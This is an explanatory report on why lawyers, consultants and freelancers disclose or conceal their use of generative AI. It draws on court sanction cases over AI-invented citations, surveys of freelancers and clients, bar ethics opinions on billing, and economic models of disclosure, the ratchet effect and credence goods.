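# Why professionals hide or disclose their use of AI: billing, liability and reputation

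## What hiding AI use means, and from whom it is hidden

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude can draft contracts, summarise research, write code and analyse accounts. Many lawyers, consultants, doctors, freelancers, researchers and journalists now use them for part of their work. Some tell the people who pay for that work or rely on it, but many do not. Disclosure means telling a client, employer, reader or court that AI was used in a piece of work. Concealment means withholding AI use from someone who would want to know, whether by silence or by a false statement. Exposure means that someone other than the user, such as an opposing lawyer or a judge, reveals the AI use.

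Whether clients know about AI use matters more as the systems improve. According to OpenAI's *Basis completes a tax workbook 2x faster with GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, a company that builds AI tools for accountants had a model complete a 50-tab tax workbook in half the time an earlier model took. Two months later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. So AI can do a good deal of professional work, but someone competent still has to check it, and a client who doesn't know AI was used won't know to ask whether anyone checked.

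### One brief, from hand to hand

A brief in an insurance dispute, described in a sanctions order from the Central District of California (2025), shows how knowledge of AI use gets lost as work passes from one person to another. Lawyers from two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jackie Lacey in her suit against the insurer State Farm. In April 2025 they had to file a ten-page brief on whether State Farm could keep certain documents private.

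A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline that included legal research, and sent it to K&L Gates. His colleagues there did not know he had used AI, and they did not ask. They worked the material into the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed as special master to handle a dispute over documents. Wilner did not know about the AI either. He found the argument persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked up the decisions it cited. At least two of them did not exist, and about nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way.

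Wilner emailed the lawyers about two citations that he could not verify. Later that day K&L Gates sent a revised brief without those citations, thanked him for catching "inadvertently included" errors, and left about half a dozen other AI errors in the text. He learned about the use of AI only after he ordered the lawyers to explain themselves and they gave sworn statements.

By the time of the sanctions hearing, the lawyers had told their client, Lacey, what had happened. Wilner threw out the briefs and refused to issue the orders she wanted about State Farm's documents. He accepted that she would bear the consequences although she was not at fault. The two firms had to pay $31,100.

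Wilner found out because the AI had made things up. If every citation had been sound, the outline could have been passed along without the same people learning where it came from, and no court would have had reason to write about it. Court records are therefore good evidence of how hidden use goes wrong, but they are almost useless for judging how common it is.

Consulting firms have a similar chain, from analyst to manager to partner to client. Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025), in *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, call undisclosed AI use at work "shadow adoption". They analyse it with agency theory, the branch of economics that studies people who act for someone else and know more than that person does. A manager who doesn't know that an analyst used ChatGPT may assume the analyst worked long hours, and may then pass wrong information about costs to the partner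 and the client. The client then has a false idea of how much work was done, although nobody above the analyst has lied. Yang and colleagues derive this risk from the theory and did not observe it on real invoices.

### Employers, clients, readers and courts

Among the people from whom AI use is hidden, the boss is usually the closest to the work. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, dealt with an immigration law firm whose lawyers said they had banned AI. Unlicensed law graduates wrote the firm's legal arguments, and a senior lawyer signed the briefs but did not normally check the citations. After the court found invented cases in the briefs, he and a colleague conceded that the graduates had probably used AI despite the ban.

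This kind of ignorance does not protect the supervisor. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a judge in the Northern District of California sanctioned the managing partner of another California firm over a junior colleague's AI-assisted brief. The partner told the court that he had not helped to draft it, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Rules Senior Lawyers Liable for AI-related Errors by Junior Staff* (2026), but his name was on the filing. Employers can still have reasons not to check how their staff use AI. Yang and colleagues cite a January 2024 ruling of the Hamburg Labour Court that a company that lets staff use ChatGPT through private accounts is not monitoring them so long as it does not know who uses the tool, when, or how much. On that reasoning, finding out could change the employer's legal position.

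Clients pay for a result and often see nothing else. Freelancers deal with them directly, which makes freelance work a convenient place to study what each side believes. Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, interviewed and surveyed freelancers and surveyed clients. Most of the freelancers thought clients could usually recognise AI-assisted work by looking at it, but the clients were much less confident that they could. A freelancer who thinks the client already knows will not feel that saying nothing hides anything, and one interviewee took a client's lack of comment as consent.

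When a firm stands between the worker and the client, it may be unclear who should tell the client about AI use. Cornelia Walther, a visiting scholar at the Wharton School, asks whether the duty belongs to the individual, the manager or the company. She notes that some consulting firms now attach AI notices to the work they deliver, while others address AI use in the engagement letter, the contract that begins a job. A client who reads a general clause in that letter may learn that the firm uses AI, but not that AI wrote a particular memo.

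Most readers of an article or a scientific paper have no contract with the author and no practical way to ask whether AI was used. The author's duty to them depends on what the author promises by putting their name on the text. Kevins (2026), in *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C*, considered this question in the case of a New York lawyer who had copied from a stranger's brief, and quoted an ethics opinion of the New York City Bar. On that view, a lawyer who signs a brief takes responsibility for its contentions but does not claim to have written it. Academic papers differ because they purport to present the author's own work and analysis. If that is right, a researcher who hides AI-written analysis breaks a promise to readers that lawyers do not make to judges when they sign briefs.

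Courts and regulators mostly care about accuracy. The Ninth Circuit noted that its rules do not directly regulate how a lawyer prepares a filing, but that whoever signs it confirms they have reviewed it and is responsible for what it contains. Individual judges can require more. Peter Kang, the magistrate judge in the Northern District of California case, requires lawyers who use AI to keep records, such as their prompts, that would prove they followed his rules, in case he asks.

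### Silence, waiting for the question, and false denial

Kang's requirement fits a habit that freelancers developed on their own. Hwang and colleagues found that the most common of five practices among the freelancers they interviewed was passive disclosure, which means admitting AI use only when asked. A few never mentioned AI. Others decided case by case, mentioned it while stressing that they had kept control of the result, or declared it from the start in proposals and contracts. Most of those who waited to be asked did so out of awkwardness rather than fear. Raising the subject felt odd to them, much like telling a manager which email program they use.

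Passive disclosure amounts to concealment only when the client would want to know about the AI use. A freelancer who says nothing to such a client is concealing it, even if they would have answered a question honestly. About a quarter of the clients in the survey expected freelancers to bring the subject up themselves, so a fair amount of well-meant silence is probably concealment.

False statements are easier to classify, though the line is not always sharp. The lawyers before the Ninth Circuit first filed a brief that did not mention AI, which broke no rule. The senior lawyer then described two invented cases as "typographical errors". At the hearing, his colleague told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded a few minutes later that somebody might have. The judges held that he could not have known his denial to be true, and that the duty of candour covers uncertainty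 as well as facts. In a separate case, the senior lawyer filed a notice that called two invented citations "errors" and replaced them with real ones. Nothing in the notice was literally false, but the judges found it inadequate because it did not disclose that the cases never existed. They suspended both men from practice before the court for six months and indicated that an early admission might have brought a lighter penalty.

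A denial can also be impossible to check. The lawyer before Judge Kevins admitted the copying and the false citations but denied using AI for her research. Kevins was not convinced, partly because the brief fitted the case so badly. That is weak evidence, since a brief copied from an unrelated case would fit badly whether or not AI had helped to find it. Kevins did not have to decide whether the lawyer had used AI, because the false citations were sanctionable either way.

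Professionals can also break a rule by using AI openly, or hide AI use that no rule forbids. In the Ninth Circuit case, the graduates' probable use of AI violated the firm's ban but no court rule. Many freelancers work under no rule. When Hwang and colleagues showed 100 freelancers written AI policies from clients, the freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. Under a ban, clients wanted to hear about any breach, but freelancers often reasoned that admitting one would only confirm the misconduct. A ban may therefore reduce disclosure more than it reduces AI use. However, the freelancers were only stating their intentions, and they generally meant to follow the policies as they understood them.

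What counts as AI use is also unclear. Walther gives the example of a graphic designer who generates first concepts with AI and then reworks them at length by hand. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, freelancers considered drafting an email a minor use, but clients considered it major if the email was going to a customer. Two people can therefore agree that a worker should disclose "major" AI use but disagree about whether a particular use was major.

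### How professionals charge, and what they answer for

What a client loses by not knowing about AI use depends partly on how the professional charges. Under hourly billing, a lawyer who charges $400 an hour and spends ten hours on a memo bills $4,000. If AI cuts the work to three hours, an honest bill is $1,200. Under a fixed fee of $4,000, agreed in advance for the whole task, the client pays the same in both cases and the lawyer saves seven hours. Some lawyers instead take a share of whatever the client wins, so the hours they work don't affect the bill.

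A client who pays by the hour has an immediate financial interest in knowing whether a professional used AI. A client on a fixed fee has less at stake in the current job, apart from its quality, but would like to know before negotiating the next fee.

Professional liability means that a professional must answer for work that falls below the standard of a competent practitioner. A client may sue for the loss, and a court or regulator may fine the professional or suspend their right to practise. The lawsuit before Kevins began as a claim of this kind against an architect, after the wooden frame of a house collapsed during construction. Using AI does not shift the responsibility. The Ninth Circuit considered it generally irrelevant whether a lawyer got an invented case from a machine or made it up himself.

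### Reasons to keep quiet and reasons to speak

Professionals have three motives for staying silent about their use of AI. Someone who bills by the hour and says that AI did most of the work gives the client a reason to pay less. Admitting AI use can also give a dissatisfied client or a court evidence that the professional was careless or broke a rule. Finally, people tend to think less of work and whoever made it once they learn that AI was involved, which Walther calls the "AI disclosure penalty". She concludes that silence is rational for someone who considers only their short-term self-interest, though whether it benefits them in the long run also depends on what clients infer from it.

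Professionals also have reasons to disclose their use of AI. Some clients ask about AI or write disclosure into their terms, and a professional who wants the job has to answer. The law sometimes requires disclosure too. Hwang and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act and California's AI Transparency Act, which require it in specific cases. The Ninth Circuit expects a lawyer who has filed something an AI made up to tell the court and the other side immediately, and to explain how it got into the filing. Fear of being found out is another motive, since a client who hears about the AI from somebody else can object both to its use and to not having been told.

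Some professionals want to be seen using AI because it makes them look modern or efficient. Taken too far, this leads to AI washing, which means exaggerating one's AI use or skill. The American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026) compares it to greenwashing, in which companies misrepresent their environmental record, and describes growing enforcement against it. In March 2024 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), announced settlements totaling $400,000 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, that had told clients they were using AI in ways they were not. AI washing and concealment can occur in the same firm, if the partners praise their AI in a sales pitch but don't mention it on the bill.

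## Economic theory: when silence pays

### Four ways to bill one memo

A lawyer who charges $400 an hour needs ten hours to write a memo without AI, or four hours with it, including checking. The firm can charge for the memo in four ways.

The firm can bill the four hours at $400 each, for $1,600. It can bill ten hours and collect $4,000, but nobody worked six of those hours. That is fraud however good the memo is, and bar rules on billing forbid it. The firm can agree on a fixed fee of $4,000 in advance, or raise its rate to $1,000 an hour and bill four hours, also for $4,000. Its earnings over the original ten hours then depend on whether it can sell the six freed hours to other clients at $400 each.

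| How the firm works and charges | Client pays for the memo | Firm earns in ten hours, freed hours idle | Firm earns in ten hours, freed hours sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, ten hours at $400 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 (none freed) |
| With AI, four hours at $400 | $1,600 | $1,600 | $4,000 |
| With AI, ten hours billed (fraud) | $4,000 | $4,000 | $6,400 |
| With AI, fixed fee | $4,000 | $4,000 | $6,400 |
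| With AI, four hours at $1,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $6,400 |

The fraud, the fixed fee and the higher rate bring in the same money but differ in what the client knows. A client on a fixed fee has agreed to a price for a memo and gets it. A client who sees a rate of $1,000 will probably ask why, and the honest answer is AI, so it is hard to charge a higher rate without disclosing the AI use.

For a firm with no other work, honest hourly billing is the worst of these choices, because it earns $1,600 where working by hand would have earned $4,000. A firm with clients waiting sells the six freed hours and earns $4,000, the same as before it had AI. In general, a firm that can sell h of the six hours loses $400 × (6 − h) by billing honestly. The motive to hide AI use therefore depends on demand. A busy firm could still gain $2,400 by padding the bill, but it has no lost income to recover.

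If every firm adopts AI, demand for legal work may not grow enough to fill lawyers' hours. When a ten-hour memo takes four hours, clients have to order two and a half times as many memos to keep the same lawyers busy at the same hourly rate.

Fixed fees reverse the incentive to adopt AI because the firm keeps the whole saving until the client renegotiates, whereas hourly billing at an unchanged rate passes it to the client. A busy firm on fixed fees can write two and a half memos in ten hours and collect $10,000.

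### The ratchet effect

Suppose a client buys one memo a month at $4,000, and the contract comes up for renewal every January. If the client learns that each memo takes four hours, it can offer $1,600 per memo in January, and the firm loses $28,800 over the next year. A firm that foresees this will not disclose how long the memos take. Economists call this the ratchet effect, in which people hide a productivity gain because revealing it brings lower pay or higher targets. Employees face it through quotas. An analyst who writes four memos in a 40-hour week could write ten with AI, but if she does, her employer may make ten the new target at the same salary.

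The employer would gain if the analyst revealed what she can do, and she might reveal it if she could trust the employer not to use the knowledge against her, but nobody can enforce such a promise. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) shows when an employer with many workers can overcome this problem. In the model, some workers have low costs, but the employer doesn't know which ones. A few of them come forward in each period. The employer pays them generously for a while, then cuts their pay until it only covers their costs. If it cuts their pay too early, all the other workers see it, and those who haven't yet come forward never will. The employer therefore keeps its promise as long as it expects to gain more from future revelations than it would save by breaking it.

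That solution probably works less well for AI. In the model, each worker's secret concerns only that worker. But when one analyst shows that a memo takes four hours with a chatbot, the employer also learns something about all her colleagues, so it has less to lose by breaking its promise to her.

In a preliminary paper, *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) find a similar spillover when employers train AI on records of how people work. In their two-period model, whatever workers reveal in the first period makes it easier for the employer to do without them in the second. Each worker's data also weakens the others' bargaining position. Workers respond by holding back, sometimes so much that the employer would have been better off without the AI.

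They also ran a survey experiment with 1,039 US workers. Some watched a video about what AI can do at work, and others watched a version that added that employers can train AI on surveillance data. Among workers with useful information in personal messages or their own AI prompt history, those who saw the second version were about 6% less willing to share any of it with their employer. The effect is small, and the experiment measured only what people said they would do. But a prompt history is one of the best records of how much of a job AI did, so workers who withhold theirs to keep employers from training AI on it also hide their AI use.

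The firm gains from hiding its use of AI only until competition lowers the fee. If rival firms can also write the memo in four hours and they bid for the work, the $4,000 fee will fall whether or not anyone discloses anything.

### The condition for silence

A lower fee is only one of the things that a professional can lose by disclosing. Let D stand for the whole loss from disclosure, including any discount the client demands and any work the client takes elsewhere. Let q be the chance of exposure if the professional stays silent. E is the extra loss of trust on exposure, when the client objects to the silence as well as to the AI, and S is the sanction, such as a fine, a refund or a suspension. Disclosure costs D for certain. Silence costs E + S with probability q and otherwise nothing, so its average cost is q(E + S). Silence pays when

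D > q(E + S).

Suppose the client would take $600 off the fixed fee on learning about the AI, and exposure would cost the firm $5,000 in all. Silence then pays while q, the chance of exposure, is below 600/5,000, or 12%. If exposure also meant giving the $600 discount, the limit would drop to about 11%. A firm with idle lawyers that bills ten hours for four hours of work would lose $2,400 by telling the truth. That would raise the limit to 48% if exposure still cost $5,000, but a false invoice would surely bring a heavier sanction.

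Few professionals could put figures on these terms, but the direction of each is clear enough. D includes lost credit as well as lost money. Yang and colleagues found that managers at a consulting firm undervalued analysts' contributions to work done with GPT, which gives an analyst a reason not to disclose her use of it even if disclosure wouldn't reduce her pay.

The chance of exposure depends partly on the professional. Invented citations revealed the use of AI in the State Farm brief, so a lawyer who checks every citation is less likely to be exposed. A better AI model also lowers the risk. Checking therefore protects the client, but it also makes it safer for the lawyer not to tell the client about the AI.

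Raising S can reduce disclosure. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) discusses a 2017 result by Ronald Dye in which higher damages for withholding information lead sellers to disclose less. Buyers who expect compensation are less cautious and pay more for an asset when the seller has said nothing about it, which makes silence more attractive. A later model by Schantl and Wagenhofer adds a loss of reputation for sellers who withhold. In that model, sellers with very bad news may disclose it, and a lower risk of lawsuits generally leads to less disclosure of such news. Dye's result depends on the buyer receiving the damages. A refund could similarly make a client less watchful because it insures them against a loss, whereas a fine that a lawyer pays to a court does not.

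The condition also helps to explain passive disclosure, the most common practice among the freelancers whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed. If q is 10%, silence costs $500 on average and disclosure costs $600, so the freelancer does not raise the subject. If the client asks, however, a lie that was discovered might cost $10,000 instead of $5,000. That is $1,000 on average, so telling the truth costs less than lying. A self-interested freelancer would therefore stay quiet until asked and then answer honestly. Freelancers who keep quiet out of awkwardness may never weigh these costs, but the result is the same. Fewer than one in ten of the freelancers surveyed said they would bring up AI themselves.

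### Services the client cannot judge

Clients often cannot judge the quality of professional work, so hidden AI use is less likely to be exposed. Economists use the term "credence good" for a service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after receiving it. A patient who recovers does not know whether the operation was necessary, and a client who never ends up in court may never learn whether a lawyer's memo was right.

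Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, lists three ways in which experts cheat in such markets. Undertreatment means providing less than the client needs, overtreatment means providing more, and overcharging means billing for something the expert did not provide. All three can occur with the memo. A firm overcharges if it works four hours and bills for ten. It undertreats if it skips the checking, and it has a reason to do so under a fixed fee because every hour it saves is profit. A firm with idle lawyers overtreats if it ignores the AI and spends ten hours on a four-hour job, even though it worked every hour it billed.

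Erlei's experiments use a simple market in which each consumer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and earns 10 points if an expert solves it. Experts can provide a treatment that costs them 6 points and solves either problem, or one that costs 2 points and solves only the small problem. If nothing constrains the experts, selfish ones should always provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Consumers foresee this and will pay very little, so competition pushes the price down to 3 points, and big problems go unsolved.

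Erlei then tested two remedies. Under verifiability, experts can charge only for the treatment they provided. Under liability, they have to solve the problem. Liability made markets between humans more efficient, but verifiability did not. Audited timesheets, a kind of verifiability, would remove the six false hours from the invoice but would not stop a firm from skipping the checks.

In another experiment, human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model and choose the goal it pursued, such as its operator's profit or the benefit of everyone involved. These markets outperformed human-only markets, but only when consumers could see the goal. This is evidence for telling clients what goal the AI was given, such as putting their interests first, which is much more informative than saying only that AI was used.

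Clients could once roughly judge experts by their work. A rigorous memo was hard to produce, especially for someone incompetent, so rigour suggested competence. In *Three Ceilings*, Bauer (2026) argues that this inference weakens once AI can produce a persuasive memo with little effort. A client who learns that AI wrote the memo may therefore pay less, even without disliking AI itself, because the memo's polish is no longer good evidence of the lawyer's competence.

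### Why silence should give a seller away

A client who can't judge the work can still draw conclusions from what the seller leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may say nothing, but may not lie. If the label says "at least six", the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should infer that a box without a label is empty. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and might as well state the number.

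Economists call the general result unravelling. In one hypothetical case, four law firms write memos that would sell for $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 if clients knew how each firm worked. The first firm uses no AI, and each of the others relies on it more than the one before.

1. If all four say nothing, clients cannot tell them apart and pay the average, $2,500.
2. The two best firms lose by this, so they disclose how they work and get their full price.
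3. Clients now know that a silent firm must be one of the other two, and they pay $1,500.
4. The $2,000 firm loses by this and discloses as well.
5. Only the $1,000 firm is still silent, and its silence tells clients which firm it is.

Clients could infer heavy AI use without an admission or a legal requirement to disclose, because everyone with something better to report had reported it. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer can detect when the salesman is withholding something. Grossman's version also requires that claims be cheap to verify and that buyers know the seller has the information. AI use in professional work does not meet these conditions well.

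### Why it often does not

The chain begins with the firm that works by hand, which cannot prove that it did not use AI. A lawyer can show a client the prompts that produced a memo, but cannot produce a record proving that there were none. Grossman's buyers treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing, so they would give "we did not use AI" no more weight than silence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a similar problem as a common theme of later research. Unravelling fails when buyers do not know how much evidence a seller has and the seller cannot prove a lack of it.

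Disclosure can also be expensive. Suppose each of the four firms must spend $700 to document how it works before it can disclose. Clients' expectations then become self-fulfilling. If clients expect the two worst firms to stay silent, they pay $1,500 for a memo from a silent firm. The $2,000 firm would keep only $1,300 if it disclosed, so it stays silent. If clients expect only the worst firm to stay silent, they pay a silent firm $1,000, so the $2,000 firm discloses and keeps $1,300.

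So a cost of disclosure does not always produce some silence, contrary to a common claim. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) show this in a more general model in *Random Disclosure Costs*. But when several outcomes are possible, they consider the most plausible to be the one in which the market puts the highest price on silent firms, which here means that two firms keep quiet. They also fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts and found that the cost of disclosing varied widely, in ways that outsiders could not see. If the same is true of professionals, a client cannot tell whether a silent lawyer relied on AI for everything or just dreads telling the client about it.

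When sellers differ only slightly, even a small cost is enough to deter disclosure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes a market in which sellers offer information of different ages. As information gets older, each additional day affects its value less, so sellers of stale information never find it worthwhile to pay for a certificate of its age. Clients may likewise value a memo that is 80% AI-written about as much as one that is 90% AI-written, in which case neither author will bother to disclose the exact share.

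Clients may also not know whether there is anything to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts when releasing it would not harm the business. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether the manager has any news, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with none. The K&L Gates lawyers in the State Farm case didn't know AI had been used, so they had nothing to disclose, but to outsiders their silence looked the same as that of a firm that knew.

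The price a silent firm can charge in such a market depends on what clients suspect. Suppose clients would pay $4,000 for a memo written by hand and $3,400 for one written with AI, and no firm can prove that it worked by hand. Clients who never think of AI pay a silent firm $4,000. If they believe that 20% of silent firms use AI, they pay $3,880, and if they believe that 90% do, they pay $3,460. A firm that uses AI therefore gains $600, $480 or $60 by keeping quiet. In the last case, if exposure would cost the firm $5,000, silence pays only while q is below 1.2%, so hiding AI use is hardly worth the risk. A firm that still works by hand then loses $540 on every memo because it can't prove that it deserves the full price.

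Clients may take a long time to become that suspicious. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which an informed player could reveal information to another player or withhold it. Informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, whereas unravelling would have led everyone except those with the worst news to reveal it. Many of the uninformed players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Buyers of credence goods get little feedback, since they may never find out whether a silent professional used AI.

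When sellers cannot prove how good their product is, Grossman suggests they offer a warranty instead. A car maker can't easily describe how well it built a car, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. A law firm could likewise promise to compensate a client if a memo turns out to be wrong, and the client would then have less need to know who or what wrote it.

Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, sees limits to this. If a bad memo would cost the client $4,000 but the client could prove only 85% of failures, the firm that supplied it has to promise to pay about $4,700 for the client to come out even on average. Proof gets harder if the client checks the memo with the same AI model that wrote it, because that model tends to miss its own errors. If this hides 40% of the failures the client could otherwise have proved, the firm has to promise about $7,800. Bauer estimates that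 US courts will enforce agreed damages only up to roughly the actual loss, here $4,000, so the firm could not make a binding promise of $7,800. Bauer chose the 85% and 40% figures for illustration.

### A model of mandatory disclosure

If markets don't reveal AI use, someone can require disclosure. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) ask when a content platform such as YouTube gains from requiring it. The platform takes a commission on creators' earnings, which rise when viewers value their content more. The values below for c, r, β and k come from the paper. The value for δ matches the memo, which takes four hours instead of ten.

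| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Quality of AI content, when human content has quality 1 | 1 |
| c | Cost of making the content by hand | 0.5 |
| δ | Share of that cost that remains when AI does the work | 0.4 |
| r | Platform's commission | 0.3 |
| β | Chance that the platform's detector classifies content correctly | 0.6 |
| f | Share of its value that AI content keeps once viewers see the label | 0 to 1, depending on the creator |
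| k | Share of the remaining value that survives if the platform catches a creator hiding AI use | 0.8 |
| p | Penalty for getting caught | Set by the platform |

Under a disclosure rule, a creator has three choices with these payoffs:

- Work by hand: 1 − r − c
- Use AI and disclose it: (1 − r)fv − δc
- Use AI and conceal it: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

The last formula combines two outcomes. With probability β, the detector catches the creator, who then faces the label, the loss of trust and the penalty. Otherwise, viewers assume a human made the content and value it at the full v.

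Comparing concealment with disclosure gives the silence condition again, with D = v(1 − f), q = β, E = v(1 − fk) and S = p. Here E includes the discount that the label alone would have caused.

With the example values and no penalty, every creator earns 0.20 by working by hand. At f = 0.2, where the audience dislikes AI, concealing its use would earn 0.15 and disclosing it would lose money, so the creator works by hand. At f = 0.5, concealment earns 0.25 and disclosure 0.15, so the creator conceals. At f = 0.9, where the audience hardly minds AI, disclosure earns 0.43 and concealment 0.38, so the creator discloses. Creators therefore hide AI use when their audiences dislike it enough that disclosure would earn less than concealment, but not so much that working by hand would earn more.

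In this example, a penalty of about 0.17 is enough to end concealment. Only about half of the creators who had been hiding their AI use start disclosing it, while the rest go back to working by hand. A penalty that seems to make creators more honest may therefore work partly by reducing their use of AI.

In the model, a disclosure rule benefits the platform only when both the quality of AI content and the cost savings are intermediate. If AI content is poor, the rule discourages its use but adds too little engagement to justify it. If AI content is excellent, labels and penalties make viewers undervalue the platform's best material. With the example values, the rule raises the platform's revenue by about 7% when v is 1 and lowers it by about 7% when v is 2, compared with relying on the detector alone.

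As AI improves, the best penalty first rises but eventually falls to zero. In the example, it climbs from 0.17 when v is 1 to 0.37 when v is 1.3, because better AI makes concealment more tempting. It stays at that level until v is about 1.76, and the platform tolerates some concealment in this range. Above 1.76, the penalty drops to zero, nobody works by hand, and about three quarters of creators hide their AI use while the rest disclose it.

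Better detection does not help the platform at that stage, because each correct flag lowers the value of good content. In all the cases Wu and colleagues consider, creators as a group earn less with a disclosure rule than without one.

### From platforms to professions

The creator's side of the model fits professional work fairly well. Lawyers and consultants can also work without AI, use it openly or hide their use of it. They lose something by disclosing and more by getting caught, and detection is unreliable. Their clients differ in how much they mind AI use, so the pattern of concealment in the middle is plausible for these professionals too.

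The model assumes that creators keep whatever AI saves them, as a firm on a fixed fee does. A firm that bills honestly by the hour passes the saving to the client, so it has less reason to use AI. The model also covers only a single piece of content, so it can't capture a ratchet effect at the next negotiation.

Wu and colleagues assume that viewers respond to quality, but clients often cannot judge the quality of a credence good. They also hold the detector's accuracy fixed as AI improves. In professional work, an error often exposes the use of AI, so better AI would probably make exposure less likely and silence more attractive than the model implies.

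Another assumption is that a human creator wrongly flagged by the detector can appeal at no cost and always wins. This leaves out the difficulty of proving that one did not use AI. A falsely accused lawyer or researcher would have to spend time on an appeal that might fail, so a strict rule could hurt people who had nothing to disclose.

The prediction that penalties for concealment fall as AI improves is the part of the model that carries over least to professional work. The platform stops punishing concealment because it earns a commission on good AI content, hidden or not. Courts and professional regulators earn nothing from a better brief and have to deal with the false ones, so better AI doesn't give them the same reason to lower the penalty. A consulting firm that sets rules for its own analysts is more like the platform, since it profits from their output and may prefer not to ask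 how they produced it.

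## Hourly billing: ethics rules, client contracts and fee data

### What a lawyer may charge for

In the United States, the American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that states adapt, and its ethics committee publishes opinions on how to apply them. The opinions are not binding, but state bars rely on them heavily. Under Formal Opinion 512, the committee's July 2024 opinion on generative AI, lawyers who charge by the hour must bill for the time they actually spend. A lawyer who takes 15 minutes to give an AI tool the facts for a court filing can charge for those 15 minutes and for the time she spends checking the draft, but not for the hours she would have needed without the tool.

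The states have followed the ABA on this point. In a 2025 ethics opinion, the Alaska Bar Association listed AI guidance from bar bodies in twelve other jurisdictions. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026) gives the example of a brief that would have taken four hours to write but that AI drafts in ten minutes. The lawyer cannot bill four hours, but she can bill for reviewing and correcting the draft, as she could if a junior colleague had written it.

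Neither the ABA nor Alabama limits review time, and a client has no good way to tell whether checking a brief should take one hour or three. A lawyer who wants to recover some of the lost income could check slowly or round up, without billing for time the AI saved. Legal regulators in New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia addressed this in a joint statement in December 2024. They also require bills to reflect the work actually done, but add that AI should not unnecessarily raise a client's costs above those of traditional methods, for example through time spent verifying its output. If a brief would have taken four hours by hand, drafting and checking it with AI should not normally cost the client more than those four hours would have.

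### Who keeps the saving on a fixed fee

Opinion 512's guidance on fixed fees is more controversial. The ABA committee wrote that if AI lets a lawyer finish much faster, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable. A firm that moved from hourly billing to fixed fees to keep the savings from AI could therefore face an ethics complaint.

Critics of ABA Formal Opinion 512 objected to its limits on alternatives to hourly billing, such as flat fees, but not to its hourly rule. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, found the limits on hourly fees understandable but those on the alternatives potentially troubling. *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice*, published by LLRX, likewise sees "no big controversy" in billing for actual time but argues that the committee went wrong on flat fees.

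The Supreme Court of Virginia sided with the critics in *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), approving the state bar's position that charging the same non-hourly fee with AI as without it is not in itself unreasonable. Time and labour are only one factor in whether a fee is reasonable, alongside skill, results and what others charge locally. AI may even raise the skill required, since a lawyer has to recognise when its output is wrong. The market may eventually bring fees down, but in the bar's view the ethics rules should not force a lawyer to give up the whole gain while clients still get value for their money.

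The two positions are closer than the dispute suggests, because both require someone to look at the particular fee. The ABA committee wrote that an unchanged flat fee "may be" unreasonable, and the Virginia court held only that such a fee isn't automatically unreasonable. But a Virginia lawyer can start by assuming she may keep the saving unless the fee is excessive for some other reason, an assumption that a lawyer who follows Opinion 512 can't make.

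Virginia's reliance on the market works better for some clients than for others. A company that pays lawyers to draft fifty contracts a year will notice when another law firm charges less, but someone who gets divorced once probably won't, and may pay a price set before AI.

The Virginia opinion lets a lawyer keep her fee even when a tool has greatly reduced her time on the case. But she must always explain the fee adequately, and a client may need more explanation when a tool has saved that much time. It would be hard to give that explanation without mentioning AI.

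### Paying for the tools

Lawyers also have to decide who pays for the AI itself. Under Opinion 512, a tool that a firm uses for its work generally, such as AI built into its word processor, is overhead that the hourly rate already covers. When an outside supplier charges the firm for each use, the firm can pass on the actual cost if the client has agreed. Lawyers cannot charge a client for learning to use a tool they will use regularly for others, unless the client asked for that tool and agreed to pay for the learning. The Alabama State Bar treats AI subscriptions as overhead unless the client agrees otherwise in writing, and compares them to the legal databases that firms have long paid for themselves.

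Under this arrangement, an honest firm that bills by the hour pays for the software and then bills fewer hours because of it. If the firm could charge for each use, it would at least recover the cost of the software, and the client would see AI on the bill.

In England, the losing side in a lawsuit usually has to pay the winner's reasonable costs, so the issue has also come up when judges decide what the loser owes. Gordon Exall (2026), a barrister who writes the blog *Civil Litigation Brief*, discussed a widely publicised case in which people who had represented themselves won an appeal. The judge allowed them to recover an AI subscription as a disbursement, meaning an out-of-pocket expense. Even though they had no lawyer, the judge still had to consider whether their costs were reasonable and proportionate.

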